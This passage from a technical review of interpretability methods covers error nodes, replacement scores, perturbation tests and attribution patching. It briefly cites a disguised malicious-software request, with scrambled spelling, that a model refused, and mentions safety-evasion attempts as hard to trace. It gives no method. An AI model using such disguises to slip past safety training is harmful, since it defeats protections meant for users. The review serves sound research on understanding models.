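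A modest error term can also determine whether a feature activates. Suppose three features contribute 1.2, 0.9 and −0.4 to a target feature, a token embedding contributes 0.3, and an error node contributes 0.5. The total is 2.5, so the target activates if its threshold is 2.2. Without the error node, the total would be 2.0, and the target would stay inactive and contribute nothing to later layers. In the full replacement model, which has no error terms, many such failures can occur on the same prompt.

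### Where the trace ends

An error node has outgoing edges to later features but no incoming edges, because the graph treats it as a constant. In the original model, however, what the dictionary missed depends on the MLP's input and therefore on earlier layers. A researcher who traces a path back to an error node learns how much it contributed, but not what it represents or what produced it.

Sometimes this makes the whole graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malicious software, with the wording disguised by scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, and the researchers wanted to know what in the prompt had triggered the refusal-related features. But almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its origin. They think the CLT reconstructed this text poorly because the text was so unlike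 ordinary prompts.

This is a single example, but the same problem should arise with other unusual text, such as attempts to get around a model's safety training. Researchers often have the most reason to trace a model's behavior on such inputs.

### Completeness and replacement scores

To measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues first convert the edge weights into shares. They take absolute values and scale the inputs of each node so that they add up to 1:

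$$A_{t,s} = \frac{|w_{s \to t}|}{\sum_u |w_{u \to t}|}$$

The matrix $A$ contains the influence along single edges. $A^2$ contains the influence along all paths of two edges, with the two shares multiplied, and so on for longer paths. The total influence of each node on every other is therefore

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series is finite because edges only lead forward through the model. Multiplying $I + B$ by $I - A$ confirms the formula, since every term except $I$ cancels.

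Two scores follow from this. The completeness score takes the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes and averages it over all nodes, weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that originates in the input tokens:

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens } e} B_{out,e}}{\sum_{\text{tokens } e} B_{out,e} + \sum_{\text{errors } r} B_{out,r}}$$

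*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the fraction of paths from embeddings to logits that run entirely through features. That wording is slightly misleading, since an error node has no inputs and no path from a token can run through one. The comparison is with paths that begin at error nodes. (Marks and colleagues also report a "completeness", but theirs measures how well the model still performs without the circuit.)

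The two scores can differ a lot. Suppose a chain of features leads from a token to the output, and each node after the token gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is, but the token's share of the influence on the output is $0.8^n$ after $n$ steps. That is 80% after one step, 64% after two, 51% after three and 11% after ten.

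The published figures for the 18-layer model agree surprisingly well with this calculation. They come from dictionaries with 10 million features each:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Average path length | Completeness to the power of path length | Reported replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The agreement is only suggestive. Ameisen and colleagues list the scores next to graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", and the path lengths next to graphs for an analogy about capitals. It is unclear whether the numbers describe these individual graphs or are averages over the evaluation prompts. Real graphs also contain paths of many lengths, and some nodes receive much more input from error nodes than others.

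If the pattern is real, the CLT gets its higher replacement score mainly from shorter paths. If the per-layer transcoders had a completeness of 0.78 but a path length of only 2.3, their score would be 0.56, most of the way from 0.40 to 0.60. But the replacement score also rises when a CLT skips steps that the original model takes, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the graph is closer to the original model's mechanism.

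An exact relation connects the scores. Imagine walking backward from the output and choosing each node's next input at random, with probabilities equal to the shares in $A$. The walk ends at a token or an error node, and the replacement score is the probability that it ends at a token. If the walk takes $N$ steps on average, and if completeness is averaged only over nodes that have inputs, including the output, then

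$$1 - \text{replacement} = N\,(1 - \text{completeness})$$

For the CLT in the table, $N$ is about 2, which is smaller than the reported path length of 2.3 because $N$ also counts walks that end early at error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 for its CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base. If the scores follow the same definition, the formula gives an average of 3.9 steps for this CLT. Its replacement score is nearly the same as in the 18-layer model, despite much better completeness at each step, because its paths are about twice as long.

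### What the scores leave out

Better reconstruction doesn't always give better scores. Of the four kinds of CLT in *Cross-Layer TopK*, the JumpReLU version left the most variance unexplained (32%, compared with 27% to 29% for the others) but had the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to its larger number of active features, which gave influence more paths through features. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, an SAE with nested features reconstructed single tokens slightly worse than an ordinary one (an error of 0.167 instead of 0.162). Its features still scored higher on graphs of 300 conversations than the ordinary features did when aggregated over each turn.

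The scores are also a poor measure of how much the result depends on the errors. In the threshold example, the error node supplies only 15% of the target's absolute input, so the target counts as 85% complete, but it is active only because of the error. An error node's share of the absolute input can understate its effect even more when the features' contributions largely cancel. If two features contribute 10 and −9 and an error node contributes 1, the error makes up 5% of the absolute input but half of the net input.

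Attribution graphs also don't explain how attention patterns form, because the local replacement model freezes them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text about "Aunt Sally" that ends in "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output. It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. A graph can have very few error nodes and high scores while leaving out this central step. *Cross-Layer TopK* excluded all prompts whose answer had already appeared in the text, which avoids simple copying of this kind but not other cases in which attention patterns are important. In one such case, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, without showing how the model identified that option.

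The pruned graphs that people read score lower than the full graphs because pruned nodes count as errors. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default of 55 and 0.58 with 27. Marks and colleagues faced the same problem, as the circuit they examined by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

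A small graph can still identify the right features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, examined how Gemma-2-2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their automatic method sorted 458 features into eight groups, and they compared the result with a published graph in which a person had selected and labeled 21 features:

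| Selection | Features | Completeness | Replacement score | Answers redirected to Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 40 of 49 |
| By hand | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 38 of 49 |

The last column comes from an experiment with prompts about the other 49 states. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, searching for a strength that worked. The hand-picked features did almost as well, despite much lower scores, though only the amplified features were hand-picked because no hand-picked graphs exist for the other states. Amplifying the features with the most influence, whatever their meaning, worked in at most 6 cases, and random features never worked. The scores therefore measure how much of the influence passes through the selected features, not whether those features determine the answer.

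Hanna and Ameisen used influence in a more targeted way, to test whether Qwen3 models choose between "a" and "an" by planning the next noun, such as "accountant" after "Someone who handles financial records is". Features for the planned noun carried a larger share of the influence when a model correctly chose "an" than when it failed, but the share was never large. Switching these features off in the original model made "an" less likely. A graph with many error nodes can be good enough for a narrow claim like this, because the experiment tests the claim directly.

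### Tracing through error nodes or avoiding them

An error term depends on the activations before it, so one could in principle trace it further back. Marks and colleagues did this for SAEs, using gradients to compute edges from earlier nodes into error nodes. They only needed the effect on the output through a given error, which takes a single backward pass rather than one for each of the error's hundreds of coordinates. The resulting circuits show where an error came from and which later nodes it affected, but not what it means.

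Doing the same for transcoders would lose the exact sums that make attribution graphs attractive. The error is $\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$, so its derivative includes the derivative of the original MLP, whose nonlinearity the transcoder was supposed to bypass. Contributions computed from this derivative needn't add up to the error. For example, if a layer computes $x^2$, the slope at 3 is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18, although the output is 9.

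Engels and colleagues found that about half of a typical SAE's error is a linear function of the activation, which might offer a partial solution. One could split the error node in two and trace the linear half back exactly, leaving only the rest without inputs. Nobody seems to have tried this in an attribution graph, or to have measured how much of a transcoder's error is linear. Even if it worked, the trace would still pass through a node that nobody can interpret.

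Another way to avoid the dictionary's reconstruction error is to use the model's own neurons as nodes. *ADAG* (2026) builds graphs from only input tokens, MLP neurons and logits. It treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on the current prompt. Where the model multiplies two activations, the method halves the gradient to avoid counting their product twice. For example, $x^2$ is $x$ times $x$ and has a slope of 6 at $x = 3$, so half the slope times the input gives the correct value of 9.

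According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, graphs that include all neurons have a replacement score of 1, but they contain vast numbers of nodes, many of them hard to interpret. If researchers keep only the most active neurons, the score falls below 1, as it does with dictionaries. With 10 to 100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders had a higher replacement score than the neurons, while TopK transcoders did not. Switching to neurons therefore removes the error nodes only if the graph includes all the neurons, which makes it much larger. In a graph small enough to read, it isn't clear which basis leaves less unexplained.

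## How far the local replacement model holds when it is perturbed

Researchers use attribution graphs to predict the effects of changes, for example that weakening one feature will weaken another. The local replacement model is an exact match for the original only while nothing is changed, so this match is not evidence that the predictions are correct.

### Error terms that should change but don't

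Take one MLP layer that receives the input $x_0$ on the original prompt. The local replacement model computes $\mathrm{TC}(x) + \varepsilon$ there, with the constant $\varepsilon = \mathrm{MLP}(x_0) - \mathrm{TC}(x_0)$. If something earlier in the model shifts the input by $\delta$, the right error term would be $\mathrm{MLP}(x_0+\delta) - \mathrm{TC}(x_0+\delta)$, but $\varepsilon$ keeps its old value. The output is then wrong by

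$$\big[\mathrm{TC}(x_0+\delta) - \mathrm{TC}(x_0)\big] - \big[\mathrm{MLP}(x_0+\delta) - \mathrm{MLP}(x_0)\big] \approx (J_{TC} - J_{MLP})\,\delta$$

The error term cancels out of this expression, so its size doesn't determine how accurately the replacement layer responds to a perturbation. Suppose an MLP outputs 8 at an input of 4, with a slope of 2. A dictionary that outputs 6 with a slope of 2 needs an error term of 2, but its output changes by the same amount as the MLP's when the input changes. A dictionary that outputs 8 with a slope of 0.5 needs no error term, but when the input rises to 5 it outputs 8.5 instead of 10.

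These mistakes accumulate over several layers. Let $p_l$ be the change in the original model's residual stream at layer $l$ and $\hat{p}_l$ the change in the local replacement model's. For small changes and per-layer transcoders, $p_{l+1} \approx G_l\,p_l$ and $\hat{p}_{l+1} \approx \hat{G}_l\,\hat{p}_l$, where $G_l$ and $\hat{G}_l$ are the Jacobians of the whole layer, including the skip connection. The discrepancy $r_l = \hat{p}_l - p_l$ then follows

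$$r_{l+1} \approx \hat{G}_l\,r_l + (\hat{G}_l - G_l)\,p_l$$

This has the same form as the recursion for accumulated error, except that the local error is replaced by the mismatch between the two Jacobians, multiplied by the change that arrives at the layer. Error terms therefore keep the accumulated error at zero on the unchanged prompt, but a similar error builds up in the replacement model's response to a change.

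### The perturbation test

Ameisen and colleagues measured this discrepancy in their 18-layer model. They made the same change at one token position in the original model and in the local replacement model, with attention patterns frozen in both. At each later layer, they subtracted the activations of the unperturbed run from those of the perturbed run to get the net effect of the change in each model. They then compared the two effects by cosine similarity and normalized squared error.

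The researchers tried three kinds of change: adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random direction, and altering a feature at an earlier layer. They consider the last kind the closest to normal operation. A random direction may lie in dimensions that are barely active, while encoder vectors are the directions the dictionary is most sensitive to.

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. For the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the cosine one layer on was around 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change. The two measures are related. If $c$ is the cosine, $\rho$ is the length of the replacement model's response divided by the length of the original's, and the error is normalized by the squared length of the original response, then

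$$\frac{\|\hat{p} - p\|^2}{\|p\|^2} = 1 + \rho^2 - 2\rho c$$

| Cosine | Relative length of the replacement's response | Normalized squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6.4 |

The reported averages are compatible with a response of the right length or one about 60% as long. Predicting that the change has no effect would give an error of 1, so any prediction with a larger error is worse than assuming no effect.

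A cosine of 0.8 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds if the activations come from the residual stream, because the skip connection carries the original change forward in both models. Suppose the next layer of the original model responds to a change by adding a vector three quarters as long, at right angles to it. A replacement whose dictionary doesn't respond at all would keep only the original change, and would still reach a cosine of 0.8 with an error of 0.36. The score should therefore be compared with the score obtained when the dictionaries' output is held constant. This example is invented, so it isn't evidence that the CLT was unresponsive.

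The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The direction of the response became gradually less accurate, at about the same rate for CLTs of all sizes, though those with the largest dictionaries did slightly worse. Ameisen and colleagues call the errors in the response's magnitude catastrophic, and these errors were worse for larger dictionaries.

In contrast, larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error and higher top-token agreement. So in a real language model, accuracy on the unchanged prompt can improve while accuracy under perturbation gets worse, and choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction error may mean choosing one that responds less accurately to perturbations.

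CLTs and per-layer transcoders performed nearly equally here, so the advantage of CLTs is much smaller than in replacement scores. Normalized error depends on how large the change is, so Ameisen and colleagues scaled each change to alter layer 6 by a fixed proportion of its size. The cosines were broadly similar. Per-layer transcoders had a lower normalized error one layer after the change, but in the largest ones errors accumulated slightly faster over several layers than in CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs may benefit from their shorter paths.

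### Whether missing normalization explains the sizes

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the local replacement model gets the sizes wrong because it doesn't recompute its normalization denominators. When a change makes the residual stream vector longer, the original model divides the next layer's input by a larger number, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the number recorded on the undisturbed run.

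The effect of freezing the normalization denominators depends strongly on the size and direction of the change. If the change points along the residual stream, normalization in the original model removes it almost completely, while the replacement model keeps it in full. If the change is at right angles to the stream, the two models hardly differ while it is small. A change a tenth as long as the stream raises the original model's denominator by only 0.5%. A change as long as the stream raises it by 41%, so the next layer receives only 71% of what it would receive with the frozen denominator.

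A small calculation shows what follows over many layers. Suppose the stream has a constant length of 1 and a change of length 0.1 enters at right angles to it. Each layer adds 30% of the change as it receives it after normalization, in the same direction:

| Layers after the change | Length with frozen denominators | Length with recomputed denominators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
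| 12 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 6.7 | 2.7 |

The change grows exponentially when the denominators are frozen. When they are recomputed, growth becomes roughly linear once the change's norm exceeds that of the residual stream. The direction is the same in both columns. This matches the observed pattern well, since after many layers the direction is moderately wrong and the size is severely wrong. It also fits that the error depends on the size of the change, although curved MLP responses and feature thresholds would cause such a dependence too.

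But normalization can't be the whole explanation. Freezing the denominators only stops normalization from damping a change, and in this example that makes little difference until something else has made the change large. More importantly, dictionaries of all sizes run with the same frozen denominators, so freezing alone doesn't explain why the larger ones do worse. Larger dictionaries might amplify a change more, perhaps because the change activates more features that were inactive before, which the local replacement model allows.

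The dictionaries may also lack damping that the original MLP layers provide. In GPT-2 Large, the activation plateaus, where small disturbances have almost no effect, remained when normalization was removed and depended on the MLP layers. Freezing the denominators in the original model as well, as Ameisen and colleagues did with attention, could separate the two explanations. If the sizes then agreed, normalization would be the main cause of the mismatch, and if they still differed, the dictionaries would be.

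### How to change a cross-layer feature

The perturbation test compares the two models in general. To check a particular graph, researchers change a feature in the original model and record whether later features and the output change as the graph implies. This is harder for CLTs because one feature writes to many layers, so adding a multiple of its decoder vectors at every layer risks counting its effect twice.

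Suppose that on some prompt the MLP at layer 2 writes 1 unit along a direction, and the MLP at layer 3 reads this unit and writes another. A CLT can describe both writes with a single feature at layer 1 that writes 1 unit to layer 2 and 1 to layer 3. To remove the feature, a researcher subtracts 1 unit at each of these layers. But the subtraction at layer 2 also stops the MLP at layer 3 from writing its unit, and the researcher still subtracts 1 there, so the residual stream ends up 3 units lower instead of 2.

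Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. They choose a range of layers and compute in advance what each MLP output in it should be after the change to the feature.
2. They fix the MLP outputs in this range at those values.
3. From the last layer of the range onward, the model runs normally, except that attention patterns stay frozen.

In the example, the output of layer 3 is set to 0 and nothing can lower it further. However, the change then has no indirect effects within the range. Features for the word "Analytics" in a prompt about an acronym mostly influence the answer through other features at layer 13 and beyond. A range that ends before layer 13 lets those later features respond, while a longer range overwrites part of their response. If the range covered every layer, all MLP outputs would be fixed and the experiment would no longer test how the model responds.

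The alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features in the range after each step so that they reflect the change. It captures the knock-on effects in the CLT rather than those in the original model. Errors can also cascade through repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking graphs.

### Effects that come for free

Ameisen and colleagues point out that constrained patching is almost certain to confirm the direct effects in a graph. Suppose a graph claims that feature A directly excites feature B. If a researcher removes A's output from the original model, the change in B's input is the weight of the edge from A to B, because both are computed along the same linear paths. Confirmation is guaranteed when the patched range ends at the layer where B reads the residual stream.

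For example, if A contributes 2 units to B's input, removing A lowers B's input by 2 no matter how badly the dictionary approximates the MLP layers. The original model has no B, only an MLP whose input changes when A is removed. Whether that MLP then writes what B would have written, so that C falls and X becomes less likely, depends on the original model, so only this second step can fail in an informative way.

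### Evidence that the graphs predict interventions

Two experiments tested the graphs statistically, each on 20 prompts. In the first, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured the KL divergence of the output from the undisturbed run. They compared this effect with three predictors: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its total influence along all paths. Total influence predicted the effect best and activation worst. This is good evidence for the graphs' multi-step paths, because if those paths were wrong, total influence would not predict the effect better than direct edges do.

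The second experiment measured the relative change in every later feature when each feature was switched off over three layers, starting at its own. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph. In the three examples plotted, few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it would still be 0.72 if every prediction were ten times too large. The comparison also used absolute values, because influence has no sign, so a feature that the graph shows as excited but that the intervention inhibited would count as a success. Pairs connected mainly by a direct edge also raise the score almost automatically. A correlation restricted to pairs without a strong direct edge would better test the multi-step paths in the graphs.

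Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of three layers was arbitrary, and small choices like this can change the result considerably. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that scores for circuits are very sensitive to details of how researchers remove the rest of the model.

In one case study, Ameisen and colleagues examined how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". They set groups of features to the negative of their normal activation. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features that promote its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA".

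A sharper test used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The model did handle the last digit and the approximate size separately, but the exact answer could not be predicted from the graph.

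*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to nine more behaviors of Haiku. In one, the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas using a representation of Texas, which the researchers could manipulate directly.

### Why both results can be true

Ameisen and colleagues note that the poor scores many layers after a perturbation seem at odds with these successes. Several facts in their descriptions of the experiments help reconcile the two. Some mean that the successes are real but limited, and others make the experiments easier to pass.

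The interventions mostly tested whether the predicted direction of a change was right. A prediction that the answer "DAG" becomes less likely is correct whether its score falls by 1 or by 10. In the perturbation test, direction was predicted much more accurately than size, which explains a good part of the contrast between that test and the interventions.

The graphs' predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers after the change but much worse for effects many layers later. A claim about two features in neighboring layers can therefore be sound even when a chain of features traced through the whole model is not.

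The experiments also usually changed whole groups of related features. If the errors in the features' individual effects are unrelated, they partly cancel. For example, if six features each lower a target by 1, with unrelated errors of typical size 1, each feature's error is as large as its effect, but the group's effect is 6 and its error is about 2.4. Grouping doesn't help if the dictionary misrepresents the target's response in the same way for all six.

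The choice of layers is more problematic because, for each group, the researchers tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect on the output. If an irrelevant group had a 10% chance of producing a noticeable effect in any one range, and the ranges were independent, at least one of ten ranges would show an effect 65% of the time. Real ranges overlap, so the true figure would be lower. The predicted effects on intermediate features are also harder to get by chance than a change in the output alone. Still, a graph should ideally predict the effect of changing any feature at any layer, and these experiments test much less than that.

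Ameisen and colleagues could also adjust the strength of the changes. Suppressing the features that promote "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect on the answer at the normal strength of −1, but a clear one at −5. They often needed such exaggerated changes and suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanism. This is plausible if error nodes or undiscovered features carry the same information. But a strong change may push the activations so far from normal that the model produces the predicted effect for other reasons.

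Freezing attention patterns also limits both kinds of evidence, because it hides every effect that works by redirecting attention. In the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, freezing attention locked the model's answer, so no experiment with frozen attention could have tested how the model picked it. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has features for declining to answer that stay off when it recognizes a name such as Michael Jordan. Suppressing the recognition might switch them on, but a graph of the original prompt has no nodes for these features, so it can't be used to predict this.

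Overall, the experiments support the predicted direction of effects for the individual links and short chains that researchers have tested. They don't justify estimating the size of an effect from the graph, or trusting an untested path because its graph has high scores.

Bushnaq and colleagues apply a stricter standard, calling a decomposition mechanistically faithful only if every selection of its parts that includes the important ones is enough to compute the output. They consider no activation-based method, including CLTs, fully satisfactory yet by that standard.

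### Mechanisms hidden by skipped layers

The perturbation test measures how far the responses differ but does not identify which mechanism is missing. With CLTs, the intermediate step is one likely candidate. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders' Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph does not show this reinforcement.

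For example, suppose a simple model starts with a Copenhagen signal of 1 and a Denmark signal of 0, and each layer adds half of each signal to the other. After three layers, the Copenhagen signal is 1.75. A CLT feature at layer 1 could write this total directly, with no error on this prompt. If a researcher then suppresses the Denmark signal at every layer, the model's Copenhagen signal stays at 1 because nothing reinforces it. The CLT still predicts 1.75 because its graph contains no path from Denmark to Copenhagen.

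It is unclear whether the original model contains this loop, because the per-layer transcoders are approximations too. With these transcoders, one missing feature anywhere in a long chain breaks the trace. The CLT avoids such breaks by skipping steps. Ameisen and colleagues also mention a less visible shortcut, in which the CLT replaces a nonlinear computation with a linear approximation that is usually right.

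Nobody can check such a suspicion against the true circuit of a language model, but toy models allow this check because their circuits are known. In the Boolean network of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, intervening on an intermediate step would expose the one-step shortcuts of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because the network's later steps depend on that step and the CLT's don't.

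Olah's toy model shows that a per-layer transcoder can be unfaithful even within a single layer, where it skips no steps. He argues that an SAE only describes what the activations contain, so a readable dictionary can make the computation hard to follow but won't misrepresent it. A transcoder models the computation itself, and that model can be wrong even if every feature is readable and the error is small.

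In his absolute-value example, the ordinary features for the memorized point's three coordinates had turned away from that point, so they no longer activated on it. The output at that point is almost exactly right, so a graph would need hardly any error term there. But if one of the three coordinates drops slightly, the memorized feature's response has a cosine of 0.58 with the true response and a normalized error of 2, twice the error from predicting no change.

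Olah varied how often the data point was repeated and how strongly training penalized active features. The product of the two determined whether the transcoder memorized the point. Language data contains a lot of repeated text, and dictionaries need a strong sparsity penalty to be readable, so both conditions probably hold for real transcoders. A larger dictionary also has more features available for special cases. This could be one reason why the largest CLTs reconstruct best but respond worst to perturbations. Testing this would require counting memorized features in language-model transcoders with different dictionary sizes.

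## Gradient attribution through many nonlinear layers

Attribution patching, the gradient estimate of activation patching described earlier, needs no dictionary. Its estimates are inaccurate to the extent that the layers after the patched component differ from their linear approximations.

### The first-order estimate

Let $M(a)$ be a number taken from the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, as a function of one component's activation $a$ on a fixed prompt. Activation patching changes $a$ to $a + \delta$ and measures the effect $\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. By Taylor's theorem,

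$$\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta \;+\; \Phi(\delta)$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so its error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi$, where $H$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$) and the remainder $\Phi$ contains all terms of third order and above. Halving the length of a small patch halves the estimate and reduces the error to about a quarter.

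The estimate also depends on which end of the patch the gradient comes from. Take $M(a) = a^3$ and a move from 0 to 1, which has a true effect of 1. The slope at the start is 0, so the estimate is 0. The slope at the end is 3, so the estimate for the reverse move is −3 instead of −1. The average size of the two estimates is 1.5, an error of 0.5. The slope at the midpoint gives 0.75, an error of −0.25, so the first error is −2 times the second. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) derives about the same ratio between the errors from starting-point and midpoint gradients when estimating the effect of patching a whole state on mirrored sets of prompts.

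### Curvature from every later layer

The Hessian describes the whole network after the patch. Suppose the patch enters the residual stream at some layer. Let $v_l$ be the disturbance that the gradient predicts on arrival at layer $l$, which is $\delta$ multiplied by the Jacobians of the layers in between, and let $g_{l+1}$ be the gradient of the output number with respect to the stream after layer $l$. Differentiating the residual update twice gives

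$$\delta^\top H\,\delta = \sum_{l} g_{l+1}\cdot F_l''[v_l, v_l] \;+\; v_L^\top\,(\nabla^2 m)\,v_L$$

Here $F_l''[v_l, v_l]$ is the second derivative of layer $l$'s output in the direction $v_l$, and $m$ maps the final stream to the output number. Every later layer adds a curvature term, weighted by the square of the disturbance that reaches the layer and by how much the output depends on what the layer writes. The terms can have either sign, so they may reinforce or cancel each other, as local errors do in a replacement model.

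The curvature comes from five main sources, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), lists in his introduction to the method:

- The MLP activation functions. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a second derivative of 0.8 at an input of 0 and almost none at 3.
- The attention softmax. If all other scores stay fixed, an attention weight is an S-shaped function of its own score.
- The product of attention weights and the values they multiply, which is curved whenever a patch changes both.
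- Normalization.
- The final softmax, if the output number is a probability or log-probability.

Gradient attribution can miss large effects through normalization because the derivative of normalization is zero for changes along the residual stream's current direction. Suppose a patch rotates the stream by 60° without changing its length, and the output depends on the normalized stream's component along the original direction. The patch halves that component, but the gradient predicts no change.

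### A kink in the path

The function $M(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - 1)$ is a model with two nonlinear layers. It is 0 up to $a = 1$, then rises with a slope of 1.

| | From 0.5 to 3 | From 3 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 2 | −2 |
| Gradient at the starting point | 0 | −2.5 |
| Gradient plus second-order term | 0 | −2.5 |

At an input of 0.5, the second ReLU is off, so the gradient-based estimate of the effect is zero. At 3, both ReLUs are on, and extrapolating from the gradient makes the output keep falling until the input reaches 0.5, although it actually stops falling at 1. Adding the second-order term doesn't help in either direction, because the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it is undefined.

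Splitting the move into smaller steps and taking a new gradient at each one reduces the error slowly. With 5, 10 and 20 equal steps, the estimates for the forward move are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, so the error halves each time the number of steps doubles. If the function were smooth and each step included second-order terms, the error would fall to about a quarter with each doubling.

More layers make it more likely that a path is blocked. If a path runs through ten ReLUs and each is on 80% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are on only 11% of the time. If any of them is off, the gradient along the path is zero, even if the patch would turn on every ReLU that is off. A real network has many parallel paths, so its total gradient rarely vanishes, but the estimate leaves out every path that the patch would open.

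A second-order term can be useful for the smooth activation functions in most current language models, but it misses the kinks and jumps of the ReLU or JumpReLU activations that many dictionaries use.

### Saturation and cancellation

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two reasons why attribution patching overlooks important components. The first is saturation, in which the starting activation lies in a flat part of a nonlinear function and the patch moves it out. The ReLU example is an extreme case. In attention, suppose a position has a weight of 0.01 and a patch raises its score by 4.6. The weight rises to 0.50, but the gradient estimate is only 0.056, or 0.16 with the second-order term. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after the score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, and that the curve near the starting point gives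 little sign of this rise.

In the opposite case, a patch moves an activation from a steep part of a nonlinear function to a flat one, and the gradient overestimates the effect. Nanda considers overestimates less serious than underestimates because a researcher can check the highest-ranked components by actual patching, while nobody checks a component that looks irrelevant.

In Pythia-12B, many of the overlooked components were queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only from the attention weights onward. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The exact softmax accounted for most of the improvement on the set of prompts they plotted.

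The second reason is cancellation, which can happen even when no function is saturated. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly offset each other, as they do in self-repair. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is ten times too small.

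To find such cases, Kramár and colleagues recompute the gradient once for each layer, each time blocking the part that flows back through that layer's output, and average the absolute values of the results. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, so the component no longer looks irrelevant. The method needs one backward pass per layer. Of the three worst omissions it corrected among MLP neurons, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

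### Large patches and small ones

Early evidence came from Nanda's exploratory experiments on one task in GPT-2 small. The gradient approximation worked well for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but poorly for the first MLP layer and for whole residual streams. Nanda had expected it to be almost perfect for the residual stream near the final layer, since little besides a linear readout follows, but normalization made it inaccurate. He also guessed that it would work poorly in the early layers of circuits with many steps. Larger measurements have since replaced these results.

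Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated with true effects in seven models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their results by type of component include these median relative errors:

| Patched activation | Model | Attribution patching | With second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention head output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
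| Neuron, before its activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Whole MLP output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Whole residual stream | GPT-2 small | 42.1% | 14.2% |

The residual stream result confirms Nanda's, although adding the second-order term removes about two thirds of the error. The approximation is just as poor for whole MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas Nanda found a serious problem only with the first MLP in GPT-2 small.

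### Local and network curvature

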